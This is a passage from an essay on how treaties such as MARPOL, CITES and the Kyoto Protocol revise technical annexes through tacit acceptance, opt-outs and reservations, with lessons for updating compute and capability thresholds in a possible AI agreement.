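# How treaties revise technical annexes without renegotiation, and what would suit AI thresholds

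## Why technical annexes have their own amendment rules

A technical annex, which some treaties call a schedule or an appendix, contains a treaty's lists, numbers and technical rules, such as which chemicals the parties ban, how much sulphur a ship's fuel may contain, or which animals traders may not sell. These details go out of date much sooner than the treaty's main commitments, and renegotiating a treaty can take as long as negotiating it did. Many treaties therefore have a quicker procedure for changing the annex than for changing the rest of the text. In some, a change takes effect unless enough states object. In others, a majority votes for it, a small commission agrees on it, or an official decides.

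Rules for advanced AI raise the same problem, because many of them depend on a number. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, such as 10^25, or an amount of chip capacity, above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule applies, however much compute the developer used. Both kinds of threshold become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed FLOP threshold, which can lose much of its meaning within a few years. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more developers can afford to cross the threshold with models that are by then unremarkable. A capability threshold avoids both problems but depends on particular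 tests, which no longer distinguish between new models once all of them pass. An agreement that includes either kind of threshold should therefore include a way to change it.

### When a treaty has no rule of its own

Articles 39 to 41 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set the default rules for amending a treaty, which apply only where the treaty makes no other provision. Under Article 39, the parties may amend by agreement, and that agreement goes through the same steps as a new treaty. First, the states adopt a text, which fixes the wording. Adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting. Each state then decides whether to be bound by the text. Unless the states have arranged otherwise, it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to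 be bound.

Article 40 covers amendments meant for all the parties. Whoever proposes one must notify every contracting state, and each of them has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The provision that matters most here is paragraph 4: the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it. Between that party and one that has joined, the old text still governs, since it is the only text both have accepted. A state that enters the treaty later, and expresses no other intention, gets both versions, the amended one for its dealings with states that accepted the change and the old one for its dealings with the rest. (Article 41 is about a separate matter, a deal by which some parties change the treaty among themselves alone. If the treaty does not provide for such deals, they may make one only where it does not prohibit this, the other parties' rights and duties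 stay as they were, and the treaty's purpose does not suffer.)

The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the draft behind the Vienna Convention, explains why a state can sit out an amendment to a treaty it has already joined. An amending agreement is itself a treaty, and a treaty imposes no obligations on a state that is not a party to it. The Commission stated this explicitly because someone might otherwise argue that an amendment by its nature binds every party to the original treaty. It also had a practical reason. Treaties had acquired so many parties that waiting for all of them to accept an amendment had become "virtually impossible", and governments had begun bringing amendments into force among the states that were willing. The Geneva Convention of 1906 on wounded soldiers, for instance, replaced the 1864 text between the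 states that ratified it and left the 1864 text in force for the others.

An amendment that binds only the states that accept it can leave a treaty in two versions, which is sometimes absurd. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes how states used such an amendment to enlarge the Committee on the Rights of the Child from ten members to eighteen. On paper, the committee would have had ten members for some countries and eighteen for others, but the parties sensibly treated the change as binding on everyone. A pollution limit or a FLOP threshold can differ between states without absurdity, but the states under the looser version keep whatever advantage it gives them.

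### A treaty with 150 parties

Imagine a treaty with 150 parties. *Amendment*, a textbook chapter by Aust, puts the upper end at about 190, and warns that agreeing on an amendment and bringing it into force can be as hard as doing so for the original treaty. Suppose this treaty requires explicit acceptance, meaning that a change takes effect only after a set number of states have each formally accepted it. If that number is two-thirds of the parties, the change needs 100 separate acceptances.

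Each of those acts may require a legal review, a new statute and parliamentary time, even though the country's own delegates may have supported the new number. According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, many states prefer a separate ratification step because it lets them pass the necessary legislation first. But nothing forces slow states to finish. If twelve governments complete the process each year, the hundredth acceptance comes in the ninth year.

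The amendment may take effect even later, because the number of acceptances it needs can rise. Where a treaty does not specify how to count two-thirds, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who keeps the records for more than 500 treaties, bases the count on the number of parties at the time of acceptance. If 30 more states join our treaty while the amendment is waiting, it needs 120 acceptances. The United Nations handbook recommends avoiding this problem by basing the count on the number of parties at the date of adoption.

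Tacit acceptance shifts the burden of acting from a change's supporters to its opponents. An adopted change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. If the treaty sets "enough" at one-third, 50 states must object to stop the change. Under the first rule, explicit acceptance, 51 states could stop it by doing nothing. The blocking minority is almost the same size, but silence now counts as acceptance. Suppose 90 governments like an amendment and promptly submit their acceptances, 10 dislike it, and 50 never get round to responding. The amendment would be ten acceptances short under the first rule, but it takes effect under tacit acceptance because only 10 of the 50 states needed to stop it have objected.

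The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has used both explicit and tacit acceptance. None of the amendments its members adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea received enough acceptances to take effect, and some early amendments on oil pollution never took effect either. Under tacit acceptance, IMO reports, amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. That figure seems to leave out the negotiation before adoption, so the full revision lag, from the proposal of a change to the day it binds, must be longer.

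Marciniak (2022) points out in *Tacit Acceptance Procedure in Conventions* that tacit acceptance, which treats a state's silence as consent, departs from the Vienna Convention's general standard that states consent to amendments explicitly. The departure is lawful because Article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, and Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on. A government that ratifies a treaty with a tacit-acceptance clause has therefore agreed in advance that its silence can count as consent. Its parliament may be less content with that arrangement, and the United Nations handbook cautions that amendments binding on all parties can cause some states difficulties in domestic law.

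Some broader evidence suggests that procedure matters. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of 691 multilateral environmental agreements, found that agreements with their own amendment rules averaged 1.42 amendments, while those without averaged 0.10. Part of that gap must come from differences between the treaties, since negotiators are more likely to write amendment rules when they expect to need changes. A treaty with such rules can still be hard to change, because slightly more than half of the procedures in the survey let any single party veto the adoption of an amendment.

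### The body, the annex and the scope limit

The body of a treaty contains the obligations, the institutions, the voting rules and the terms of withdrawal. The annex supplies the details those obligations need. For example, an article in the body might forbid trade in listed species, and the annex would list them. The annex is just as binding as the body, and treaties commonly declare their annexes an integral part of the text, but the parties may change it under different rules.

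In principle, states could put nearly everything in annexes. In a United Nations review of treaty-making, governments considered whether to make more use of framework treaties, with their substance in annexes that a treaty body could adopt or change. Some representatives wanted greater use of simplified amendment in general, along the lines of the Universal Postal Union, while others found the subject so politically sensitive that they would discuss it only case by case.

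Drafters deal with that unease through a scope limit, a rule that sets which changes may use the simplified procedure and which need a full amendment. A government can accept less control over an annex if it knows that the annex cannot turn into a new treaty. The Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, restricts its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows simplified changes only to certain parts of its protocol and annexes, and only on administrative or technical matters. An executive council first judges whether a proposal qualifies, and if any party objects to the council's recommendation, the conference of all the parties decides.

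The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, is the most instructive example for setting thresholds. Its general rule lets the parties amend annexes by a three-fourths vote when consensus fails, and a state can opt out by giving notice within six months. But the negotiators excluded two annexes from this faster procedure: Annex A, which lists the greenhouse gases, and Annex B, which contains the protocol's most important numbers, the national emission targets. Changing either one requires the full amendment procedure, and a change to Annex B also requires the written consent of the country concerned.

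A compute threshold could easily run into the same resistance. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP may place duties on a whole group of developers who had none before, even though the change looks technical and alters only one digit. If the quick procedure covers only "technical" changes, the parties are left to argue over whether this one qualifies, unless the treaty expressly names the threshold as something the procedure may alter.

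### The procedures

*Treaty Amendment Procedures* counted 52 different combinations of rules for adopting an amendment, bringing it into force and deciding whom it binds. Seven procedures are enough for the cases that bear on AI:

- Explicit acceptance: a change takes effect only after a set number of states have each formally accepted it, and usually only for those states.
- Tacit acceptance: an adopted change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then.
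- Majority vote with opt-out: the parties adopt a change by vote, and it binds all of them except any that object or enter a reservation.
- Majority vote binding all: the vote settles the matter for every party, including those that voted against. A state that cannot live with the result has to leave the treaty.
- Consensus on a non-binding list: the participants adopt a change without a vote because nobody formally objects, which in effect gives each of them a veto. Each then carries out the list through its own national law, with no treaty duty to do so.
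- Joint commission: representatives of the parties, often only two of them, meet in a standing body and agree on changes of a kind that the treaty allows them to make there.
- Delegation: the states or the legislature empower an official or a technical body to set the number, perhaps keeping a right to overrule it.

Real treaties combine these procedures. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism has an annex listing other treaties. A proposed addition counts as adopted unless a third of the parties object within 180 days, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and only after 22 have done so. The Rotterdam Convention lets states opt out of changes to most of its annexes, but the parties can amend Annex III, its list of chemicals, only by consensus, and those amendments bind them all.

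### Blocking objections and opt-outs

In these procedures, "objection" can mean two different acts, which are often confused. A blocking objection, either alone or combined with enough others, stops a change for every state. An opt-out is an objection or reservation that exempts only the state that makes it, while the change still binds the others.

If 20 of the 150 parties object to a new limit and the treaty requires 50 objections to block it, the limit binds all 150, including the objectors unless the treaty separately excuses them. If the treaty instead lets parties opt out by objecting, the limit binds the other 130 and nothing changes for the 20. If 50 parties object, the blocking rule prevents the limit from taking effect for anyone, while the opt-out rule leaves it binding on 100 states.

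Both kinds were in use well before the Vienna Convention. The International Law Commission cited a 1949 road traffic convention, under which an amendment adopted by two-thirds of a conference bound every party except those that declared they did not adopt it. It also cited a rail freight convention, under which an amendment took effect for all parties unless at least a third objected. Some treaties let a single party block automatic entry into force. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a proposed amendment takes effect automatically only if no party rejects it within eighteen months. This is still tacit acceptance, because a state that does nothing lets the change through.

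If blocking a change takes 50 objections, a reluctant government must find 49 allies or else comply or withdraw. It can hold out for concessions if its objection alone is enough. An opt-out requires no allies and gives a state no leverage over others, so it is the easiest option for other states to tolerate. This is probably why it is popular for annexes. In the environmental survey, 53 per cent of the procedures written specially for annexes let a majority adopt a change and unwilling states opt out.

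Opt-outs reduce a rule's coverage. The parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants have added chemicals to its original list of twelve several times. *Treaty Amendment Procedures* reports that, of 20 such additions, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China eleven. The number of states that opt out can also understate the lost coverage, because the states with most reason to opt out are often those whose conduct the rule was meant to change. If the three countries whose companies train the largest AI models opted out of a lower compute threshold, it would still bind 147 of our 150 parties but might apply to almost no one.

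## MARPOL: rules that take effect unless enough states object

MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, dates from 1973. It replaced a 1954 convention on oil pollution that its parties had found very hard to amend. Under Article XVI of the older treaty, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an amendment usually needed a two-thirds majority in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and another in its Assembly. Governments then had to accept it individually, and it came into force twelve months after two-thirds of them had done so.

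Governments were slow to accept amendments. Those adopted in October 1969 took effect only in January 1978. In October 1971 the Assembly adopted amendments limiting the size of oil tankers' cargo tanks, so that a single accident would spill less oil. i-law lists these as "Not yet in force", and they will presumably never take effect, because MARPOL has replaced the convention.

Under the 1954 rule, once two-thirds of governments had accepted an amendment, it bound all the others except those that declared they did not accept it. The Assembly could also decide that an amendment was so important that any government still refusing it a year after it took effect would cease to be a party. But neither provision helped if an amendment never got the two-thirds it needed. MARPOL's negotiators kept the idea that silence could bind a state and, for most technical changes, dropped the requirement that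 two-thirds of the parties accept first.

### Article 16 step by step

MARPOL has a main body of articles and six technical annexes, some with their own appendices. The recent disputes concern Annex VI, which covers air pollution. The amendment rules are in Article 16, which South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces in full.

A party proposes an amendment by sending the text to IMO. The Secretary-General must circulate it to all IMO members and all MARPOL parties at least six months before the Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it. Every MARPOL party may take part in the committee's proceedings, even if it is not an IMO member. The committee usually approves a draft at one session, sends it out for circulation, and adopts it at a later session.

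Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. For a change to Annex VI, only the parties to that annex may vote, and IMO counts only the votes for and against. If 60 parties vote yes, 30 vote no and the rest abstain, the amendment passes with exactly two-thirds.

When the committee adopts an amendment, it also sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The amendment fails if, within that period, objections come from one-third of the parties or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume). Otherwise, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later. An amendment therefore takes at least 16 months from adoption to enter into force, or 22 months from circulation.

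A party without enough allies to block an amendment can still opt out by declaring, before the amendment enters into force, that it does not accept it. If the amendment is to an annex, the party can instead notify IMO that its express approval will be necessary, and the amendment then does not bind it until it approves. A government whose parliament must act first might well prefer the second option to a refusal.

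A state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment only. But Article 5 of MARPOL bars parties from treating non-parties' ships more favourably than their own, so a ship whose flag state has opted out may still have to meet the new rule when it calls at a port in a state that has accepted it. This limits the value of opting out, because shipping companies need foreign ports. Opting out of an AI agreement would be worth more to a state, unless the other parties controlled something its developers needed, such as chips or customers.

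Article 16 also allows explicit acceptance, and requires it for changes to the treaty's articles and for any new annex. For a change to an existing annex, tacit acceptance is the default, but the committee may choose explicit acceptance when it adopts the amendment. Two-thirds of the parties must then accept the amendment, and their fleets must make up at least half of world tonnage. The amendment enters into force six months later, but only for the parties that have accepted it. This is weaker than the 1954 rule, which also bound parties that had stayed silent once the majority had accepted.

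### The arithmetic for Annex VI

Annex VI has 108 parties, which IMO says represent more than 97 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. One-third of the parties is 36 and two-thirds is 72, so the two routes compare as follows.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances needed after adoption | None | 72, from parties with at least 50% of world tonnage |
| What stops the change | 36 objections, or objections from parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | Silence from 37 parties, or from parties with roughly 47% of world tonnage |
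| Whom the change binds | All parties except those that opt out or require their own express approval | Only the parties that accept it |
| Earliest entry into force | 16 months after adoption | Six months after the parties meet both acceptance tests |

Stopping a change takes almost the same number of states under either rule, 36 or 37, as it did in the hypothetical treaty with 150 parties. But the 36 have to object, while the 37 can stop the change by doing nothing.

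The tonnage test gives some states far more weight than others. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a very large share of the world's ships, so a group that included them could block an amendment with far fewer than 36 members. IMO's members evidently thought that states with most of the ships should be able to block shipping rules. An AI agreement that copied this test, perhaps with chip capacity in place of tonnage, would give a veto to the one or two countries with most of the chips.

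Opponents can block an amendment more easily before it is adopted. If 90 parties vote, 31 of them can defeat it, and they need only vote against it at a meeting they are already attending.

### A new emission control area

An emission control area is a stretch of sea where ships must meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particulate matter. The new North-East Atlantic area covers the territorial seas and exclusive economic zones of Greenland, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Portugal, according to *IMO MEPC 84*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

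The proposal first came up for adoption in October 2025, in the same package as the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The session ended in disagreement over the framework, and the committee adopted nothing. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the large shipping association BIMCO, called the control area and two other minor changes the "hostage" amendments. BIMCO expected some state to ask at the next regular session for them to be released from the package.

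According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), the Secretary-General circulated the amendments separately on 24 October 2025, one week after the failed session. The committee adopted them at its next session, which opened on 27 April 2026, six months and three days after the circulation. It set 1 March 2027 as the date on which they would count as accepted and 1 September 2027 for their entry into force. The 0.10 per cent sulphur limit applies twelve months after that.

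The control area will take a little over 22 months to go from circulation to entry into force, which is almost exactly the minimum. It would have entered into force sooner if it had not been bundled with the framework. *A global carbon levy*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, gave 1 March 2027 as the framework's expected start date, and the control area could have kept the same timetable. The dispute over the framework seems to have delayed it by six months.

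Russia argued that nobody had properly substantiated the case for treating such a large and varied area as a single control area, and it reserved its position. Under tacit acceptance, reserving a position does not delay the amendment. Russia can still opt out, but to block the amendment it would need objections from 35 other parties or from parties with enough shipping tonnage.

Another rule adopted with it gave parties access to fuel data for identifiable ships. Russia wanted IMO to share such data only with the consent of the ship's flag state, and several delegations agreed. The chair proposed keeping the rule but adding a paragraph, very close in wording to Article 16, that lets a party require its express approval before its ships' data go into the database. Cyprus and Germany replied that a state withholding its own fleet's data should not see anyone else's. The United States objected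 that the committee had considered new binding text without circulating it in advance, and reserved its position on those regulations. The package was uncontroversial overall, but adopting it still took some last-minute bargaining.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The framework was a much bigger change. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which IMO says produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. Each ship would have to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, counted from the fuel's extraction to its use on board, and the limits would tighten every year. A ship that missed its target could make up the difference with surplus units from cleaner ships, or buy "remedial units" by paying into a new IMO fund. The fund would reward ships using very clean fuels and support developing countries, among other things.

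In April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Approval requires a simple majority and only sends a text on for circulation. Many states abstained, the United States did not attend, and BIMCO called support "less than impressive" even then.

The committee met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt it. On the second day, Lloyd's List, in *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, reported that the United States had asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. Article 16 already allows that choice for an annex, so the headline is a little unfair, though IMO has normally used tacit acceptance for half a century. The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that explicit acceptance, the slower procedure, suited a measure that divided states so deeply and might impose large costs on trade. The American delegation said tacit acceptance was a way to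 "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal".

Most of the states that spoke, including Denmark, Canada, Australia and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India called the existing practice crucial. Supporters of tacit acceptance complained that nobody had raised the matter until that day, and feared that switching to explicit acceptance would hamper later amendments on other subjects. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty lasting years or even decades.

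The April vote suggests that the same level of support could have brought the framework into force under tacit acceptance but not under explicit acceptance. This assumes that every state that voted was a party to Annex VI, which is generous to both sides. Under tacit acceptance, the 16 opponents would have been 20 short of the 36 objections needed to block the framework, leaving aside the tonnage test. Under explicit acceptance, the 63 supporters would have been nine short of the 72 acceptances required, even if all of them had ratified promptly.

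Timing was also a problem. The drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and written fixed dates into the text, including a first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. BIMCO pointed out that under explicit acceptance some of these dates might pass before the rules entered into force, leaving it unclear whether the requirements applied retroactively.

The chair concluded that the majority favoured tacit acceptance but passed the question to a drafting group. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports in its *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) that the group left both options in the text. The committee had not chosen between them when it voted, 57 to 49, for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the session for a year.

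That vote to adjourn needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework needed two-thirds. All IMO members may vote on procedural motions, whether or not they are parties to Annex VI. A simple majority could probably also have decided the acceptance procedure, because Article 16 sets no special majority for that decision and IMO's committees ordinarily decide by simple majority.

The year's delay did not produce agreement. At the spring 2026 session, delegations largely repeated known positions, according to DNV. In late November a working group ended without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke still backed the April 2025 design, according to University College London researchers who followed the talks and whose findings were reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

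IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned session, but then gave that day to the regular committee session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) explained that this ruled out a vote, because IMO had circulated the framework for adoption at the adjourned session, not the regular one. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, quotes the Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defending the decision. He said that members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification.

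The committee instead approved the outline of a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) sets out the main changes. A single emissions target would replace the framework's two tiers at first and later split in two, but the outline gives no figures for either stage. Companies could also invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund, as a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq had proposed. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for the deferral, since most countries had backed the core of the original design.

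Talks on the new text will take place in April 2027. *The IMO Deferred the Price. It Didn't Defer the Paperwork* (Zafeiropoulos, 2026) reports Dominguez's warning that any substantive change needs another six months of circulation before adoption. If the April talks settle the wording, the committee could adopt it in autumn 2027, and it would enter into force sixteen months later, in early 2029. That fits the outline, in which the rules enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period starts in January 2030. Even with tacit acceptance and no further setbacks, the process would then have taken nearly four years from the first approval.

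Tacit acceptance shortens only the wait after adoption, and the framework was never adopted. Tacit acceptance may even have strengthened opposition before the vote, because opponents knew how hard it would be to gather 36 objections afterwards. A threshold that needs frequent revision would face the same difficulty each time the parties disagreed about the new number. They could at least avoid arguing over procedure by specifying in the treaty how amendments are accepted, instead of leaving that open until the day of the vote.

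### Does a carbon price belong in a technical annex?

Article 16 requires that an amendment to an annex "relate to the substance" of that annex and be consistent with the treaty's articles. Several states thought the framework failed this test because a fund that collects money from ships went beyond MARPOL's purpose. Ship & Bunker reported that by November 2026 several delegations were arguing that any system of mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI.

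This argument would have had much the same effect as the American demand for explicit acceptance, so opponents who won it would not have needed to win on procedure as well. If a carbon price is a new subject, it needs a new annex or a separate treaty, and Article 16 requires explicit acceptance for a new annex.

Supporters could answer that Annex VI already regulates greenhouse gases. IMO adopted energy-efficiency rules for ships in 2011 and added more in 2021, and the new fuel standard would extend them. They could argue that the price is just what a ship pays for missing a technical limit. IMO rejects the label "carbon tax" because ships would pay only for emissions above their targets, and the money would go to a dedicated fund rather than national treasuries. Its legal division advised that MARPOL could contain such a measure if the parties agreed to it. Sheeran (2024), in *The Legality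 of Revenue Disbursement from an Economic Measure*, also concluded that IMO's general competence covers a greenhouse gas price, even if some of the revenue might serve purposes other than decarbonising shipping. However, IMO's power to set a price does not mean that the price belongs in Annex VI.

The fuel standard seems to meet the test easily, since Annex VI already governs what ships burn and emit. The fund is a harder case. Rewards for clean ships are closely tied to the standard, but training programmes and help for vulnerable countries are further from the substance of an air-pollution annex. Calling the payments something other than a tax does not change that. Even BIMCO, which wanted tacit acceptance, conceded that the content was unlike anything MARPOL normally contains.

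High cost alone is a weaker objection. *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025) notes that tacit acceptance has already brought in stricter sulphur limits and the phase-out of single-hull tankers. Both were costly for shipowners, but they regulated what owners could build or burn and did not create an international body to collect and spend their money.

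No independent body checks whether an amendment is within scope. The legal division's advice left that to the parties, so the states that vote on an amendment also decide, in effect, whether it is allowed. This suggests that an AI agreement should amend its compute threshold separately from everything else. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would already be contentious, and including a licence fee in the same amendment would give opponents a credible legal reason to block both.

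### Silence and consent

The American complaint about stifled debate resembles an older legal objection, that silence is not consent. Abashidze adds a practical objection. Governments with small administrations have the most trouble following every amendment and objecting in time, and one of them may be bound by a rule against its own interests because nobody noticed the deadline.

Domestic law can make this worse. In Georgia, which Abashidze examines, major IMO conventions and amendments go through a slow parliamentary process, and the law has no mechanism for tacit acceptance. An amendment could therefore bind Georgia internationally before it has the legislation to apply the amendment.

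The usual reply, which Marciniak shares, is that states agreed to the procedure when they ratified the treaty. Abashidze adds that Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges them to honour what they agreed to. Abashidze also cites the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases to support inferring consent from silence. The case is an odd choice because the Court declined to hold West Germany bound by a convention it had never ratified, which, if anything, shows why the advance agreement matters.

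MARPOL's safeguards strengthen the reply to the complaint about small administrations. A party gets at least six months' notice before the committee considers an amendment, a vote on its adoption, and then at least sixteen months to opt out. A government that objects on principle to being bound by silence can give notice that its express approval is required, and the amendment then won't bind it unless it approves. These safeguards don't help an administration that has missed the amendment altogether, because it still has to send the notice. The complaint therefore remains a reason to give small administrations more help and clearer warnings.

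The reply also holds only if the amendment is the kind of change that states agreed to accept by not objecting. A government that joined Annex VI could foresee that its silence might one day commit it to a lower sulphur limit. It is much less clear that the government foresaw a global fund that its ships would pay into.

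## CITES: listing by vote, with individual reservations

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) dates from 1973 and has 185 parties. Its annexes, which it calls appendices, list animals and plants, and the parties vote on changes to them about every three years. A state that loses a vote can only exempt itself, one species at a time, whereas under MARPOL it could still try to gather enough objections to stop the amendment.

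The lists cover more than 40,900 species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025). Appendix I lists species that are threatened with extinction and are or may be affected by trade, and the parties prohibit commercial international trade in them. Appendix II lists species that unregulated trade could endanger. Traders may export these with a permit, which the exporting country should issue only if the trade is legal and does not harm the wild population. Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, counted nearly 1,100 species in Appendix I and about 37,000 in Appendix II. Appendix III lists species that one country already protects and whose trade it wants other countries to help control. That country can add them without a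 vote, so the amendment procedure matters only for the first two lists.

### Article XV step by step

Under the *CITES Convention (1973, as amended)*, as reproduced by Lexmea, any party may propose a change by sending the text to the CITES Secretariat at least 150 days before a conference. The Secretariat consults the other parties and, for marine species, the relevant international bodies, and circulates the responses at least 30 days before the meeting. Adoption requires support from two-thirds of the parties that vote yes or no. The change enters into force 90 days after the meeting for every party except those that make a reservation within those 90 days.

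The latest conference, in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, opened on 24 November 2025, so proposals were due by 27 June. The CITES Secretariat circulated them on 4 July in *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025) and asked for comments by 25 September. The meeting closed on 5 December, and most of the changes took effect on 5 March 2026. Those changes took a little over eight months (251 days) from deadline to entry into force, compared with MARPOL's minimum of 22 months from circulation. But a government that missed the June deadline has to wait for the next conference, in 2028, so its revision lag could be nearly four years.

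The parties can also delay the start of a particular listing. RVO's *CoP20 species changes* (2026), a notice from the Dutch enterprise agency, gives June 2027 as the start date for four water frog species, 18 months after the conference. According to the same notice, the European Union was expected to update its own species list only in mid-May 2026, about ten weeks after the CITES changes took effect.

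Article XV also has a postal procedure for changes between conferences. The Secretariat sends the proposal and its own recommendations to all parties, which have 60 days to comment. It then circulates the replies, and if nobody objects within 30 days, the change enters into force 90 days later. The whole process takes 180 days, plus the time the Secretariat needs for its part.

A single objection forces a postal vote. At least half the parties, currently 93, must then reply within 60 days, or the proposal goes to the next conference. If enough of them reply, the usual two-thirds majority decides. Governments that stay silent therefore help a proposal before anyone objects, but can keep it from passing by post afterward. Parties have rarely used the postal procedure, perhaps because any party that dislikes a proposal can easily force a vote that too few governments will answer.

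### What a reservation does

Until a state withdraws its reservation, the other parties treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. This frees the state only partly, because parties that have not reserved must still apply the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties. Those rules let them accept a non-party's papers only if those papers are comparable to CITES permits. An exporter in the reserving state therefore escapes the rules fully only when selling to countries that have also reserved or never joined. As with MARPOL's rule on foreign ports, the benefit of opting out depends on what other states do.

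Some states enter reservations but intend to resist the rule only briefly or not at all. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Signatory and Acceding States* (2019) lists the reservations that followed the 2019 conference in Geneva. Canada reserved against all the amendments because it had not finished the necessary domestic legal steps. Japan reserved on two species of mako shark and a sea cucumber, arguing that they did not meet the listing criteria, but promised to follow the export-permit procedures voluntarily.

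The deadline for reservations caused a dispute after the 2016 conference in Johannesburg. Four reservations arrived after the 90-day period ended on 2 January 2017. Switzerland, which receives reservations as the treaty's depositary, proposed to accept them unless a party objected by 24 April. Some parties objected, and by 6 April Switzerland had refused all four.

The Secretariat thought Switzerland should not have offered. The CITES Secretariat's *Procedure for entering reservations with respect to the amendments* (2017) sets out both positions. Switzerland argued that customary law allows a late reservation if every party consents, and that rejecting one without asking the parties would deprive them of that choice. Switzerland had done the same in 2005. The Secretariat replied that this practice applies to reservations a state makes when it joins a treaty. It said a CITES reservation to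 an amendment is really an opt-out, for which Article XV sets an explicit deadline, and that the treaty's drafters had caused confusion by calling both "reservations". The United Nations legal office agreed and said it would never extend such a deadline for the treaties in its care.

The Secretariat had the better argument, because importers and customs officers need to know which rules apply to a shipment, and they can't if a country might opt out months after the rules took effect. The treaty's Standing Committee reaffirmed the deadline in late 2017. The CITES Secretariat's *Reservations with respect to amendments to Appendices I and II* (2019) then proposed telling the depositary to refuse late reservations, and the parties amended their resolution on reservations to much the same effect.

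### The elephant reservations of 2019

After the Geneva conference, eight African states, mostly in southern Africa, entered ordinary reservations to opt out of the listings for giraffes and mako sharks. The news site Your Botswana reported that the giraffe listing had passed by 106 votes to 21, over the opposition of southern African countries that considered their own herds well managed. A harder dispute arose because the same eight states also tried to enter reservations on elephants, although the conference had not amended the elephant listing.

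African elephants are in Appendix I, except those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which are in Appendix II with an annotation, a note that sets the conditions for trade. The annotation allowed Botswana and Zimbabwe to export live elephants to "appropriate and acceptable destinations", a phrase defined in a separate resolution of the conference. Zimbabwe had been selling young elephants to China. In 2019 the conference revised the resolution to end nearly all exports of wild-caught elephants to zoos outside Africa. The Secretariat then changed the annotation to cite the new version, as it had done after earlier revisions, which had drawn no complaint.

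The eight states declared reservations against that update. The CITES Secretariat's *Communications concerning amendments to the Appendices received by the Depositary Government* (2022) concludes that these were invalid, because a party can reserve only against an amendment made under the treaty's procedure. But it concedes that revising a resolution can change what an annotation requires, and so amend the parties' obligations without following Article XV or giving them the chance to opt out. This seems to me to grant most of the eight states' complaint, even if they used the wrong legal form.

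The Secretariat proposed keeping references to resolutions out of future annotations and putting definitions in the appendices themselves. Any change to an existing reference would count as an amendment, so states could enter reservations to it. The Secretariat also suggested that a state entering a reservation to an annotation should stay bound by the previous wording, since otherwise an objection to one condition of trade would release the state from all of them.

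A compute threshold could create the same problem. Suppose an annex sets the number at 10^25 FLOP but leaves the method of counting to a guidance document. Whoever revises the guidance could move some models above the threshold, or others below it, without amending the annex. If the annex procedure lets states opt out of amendments, they could not use that right against a change made through the guidance.

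### Criteria and advice

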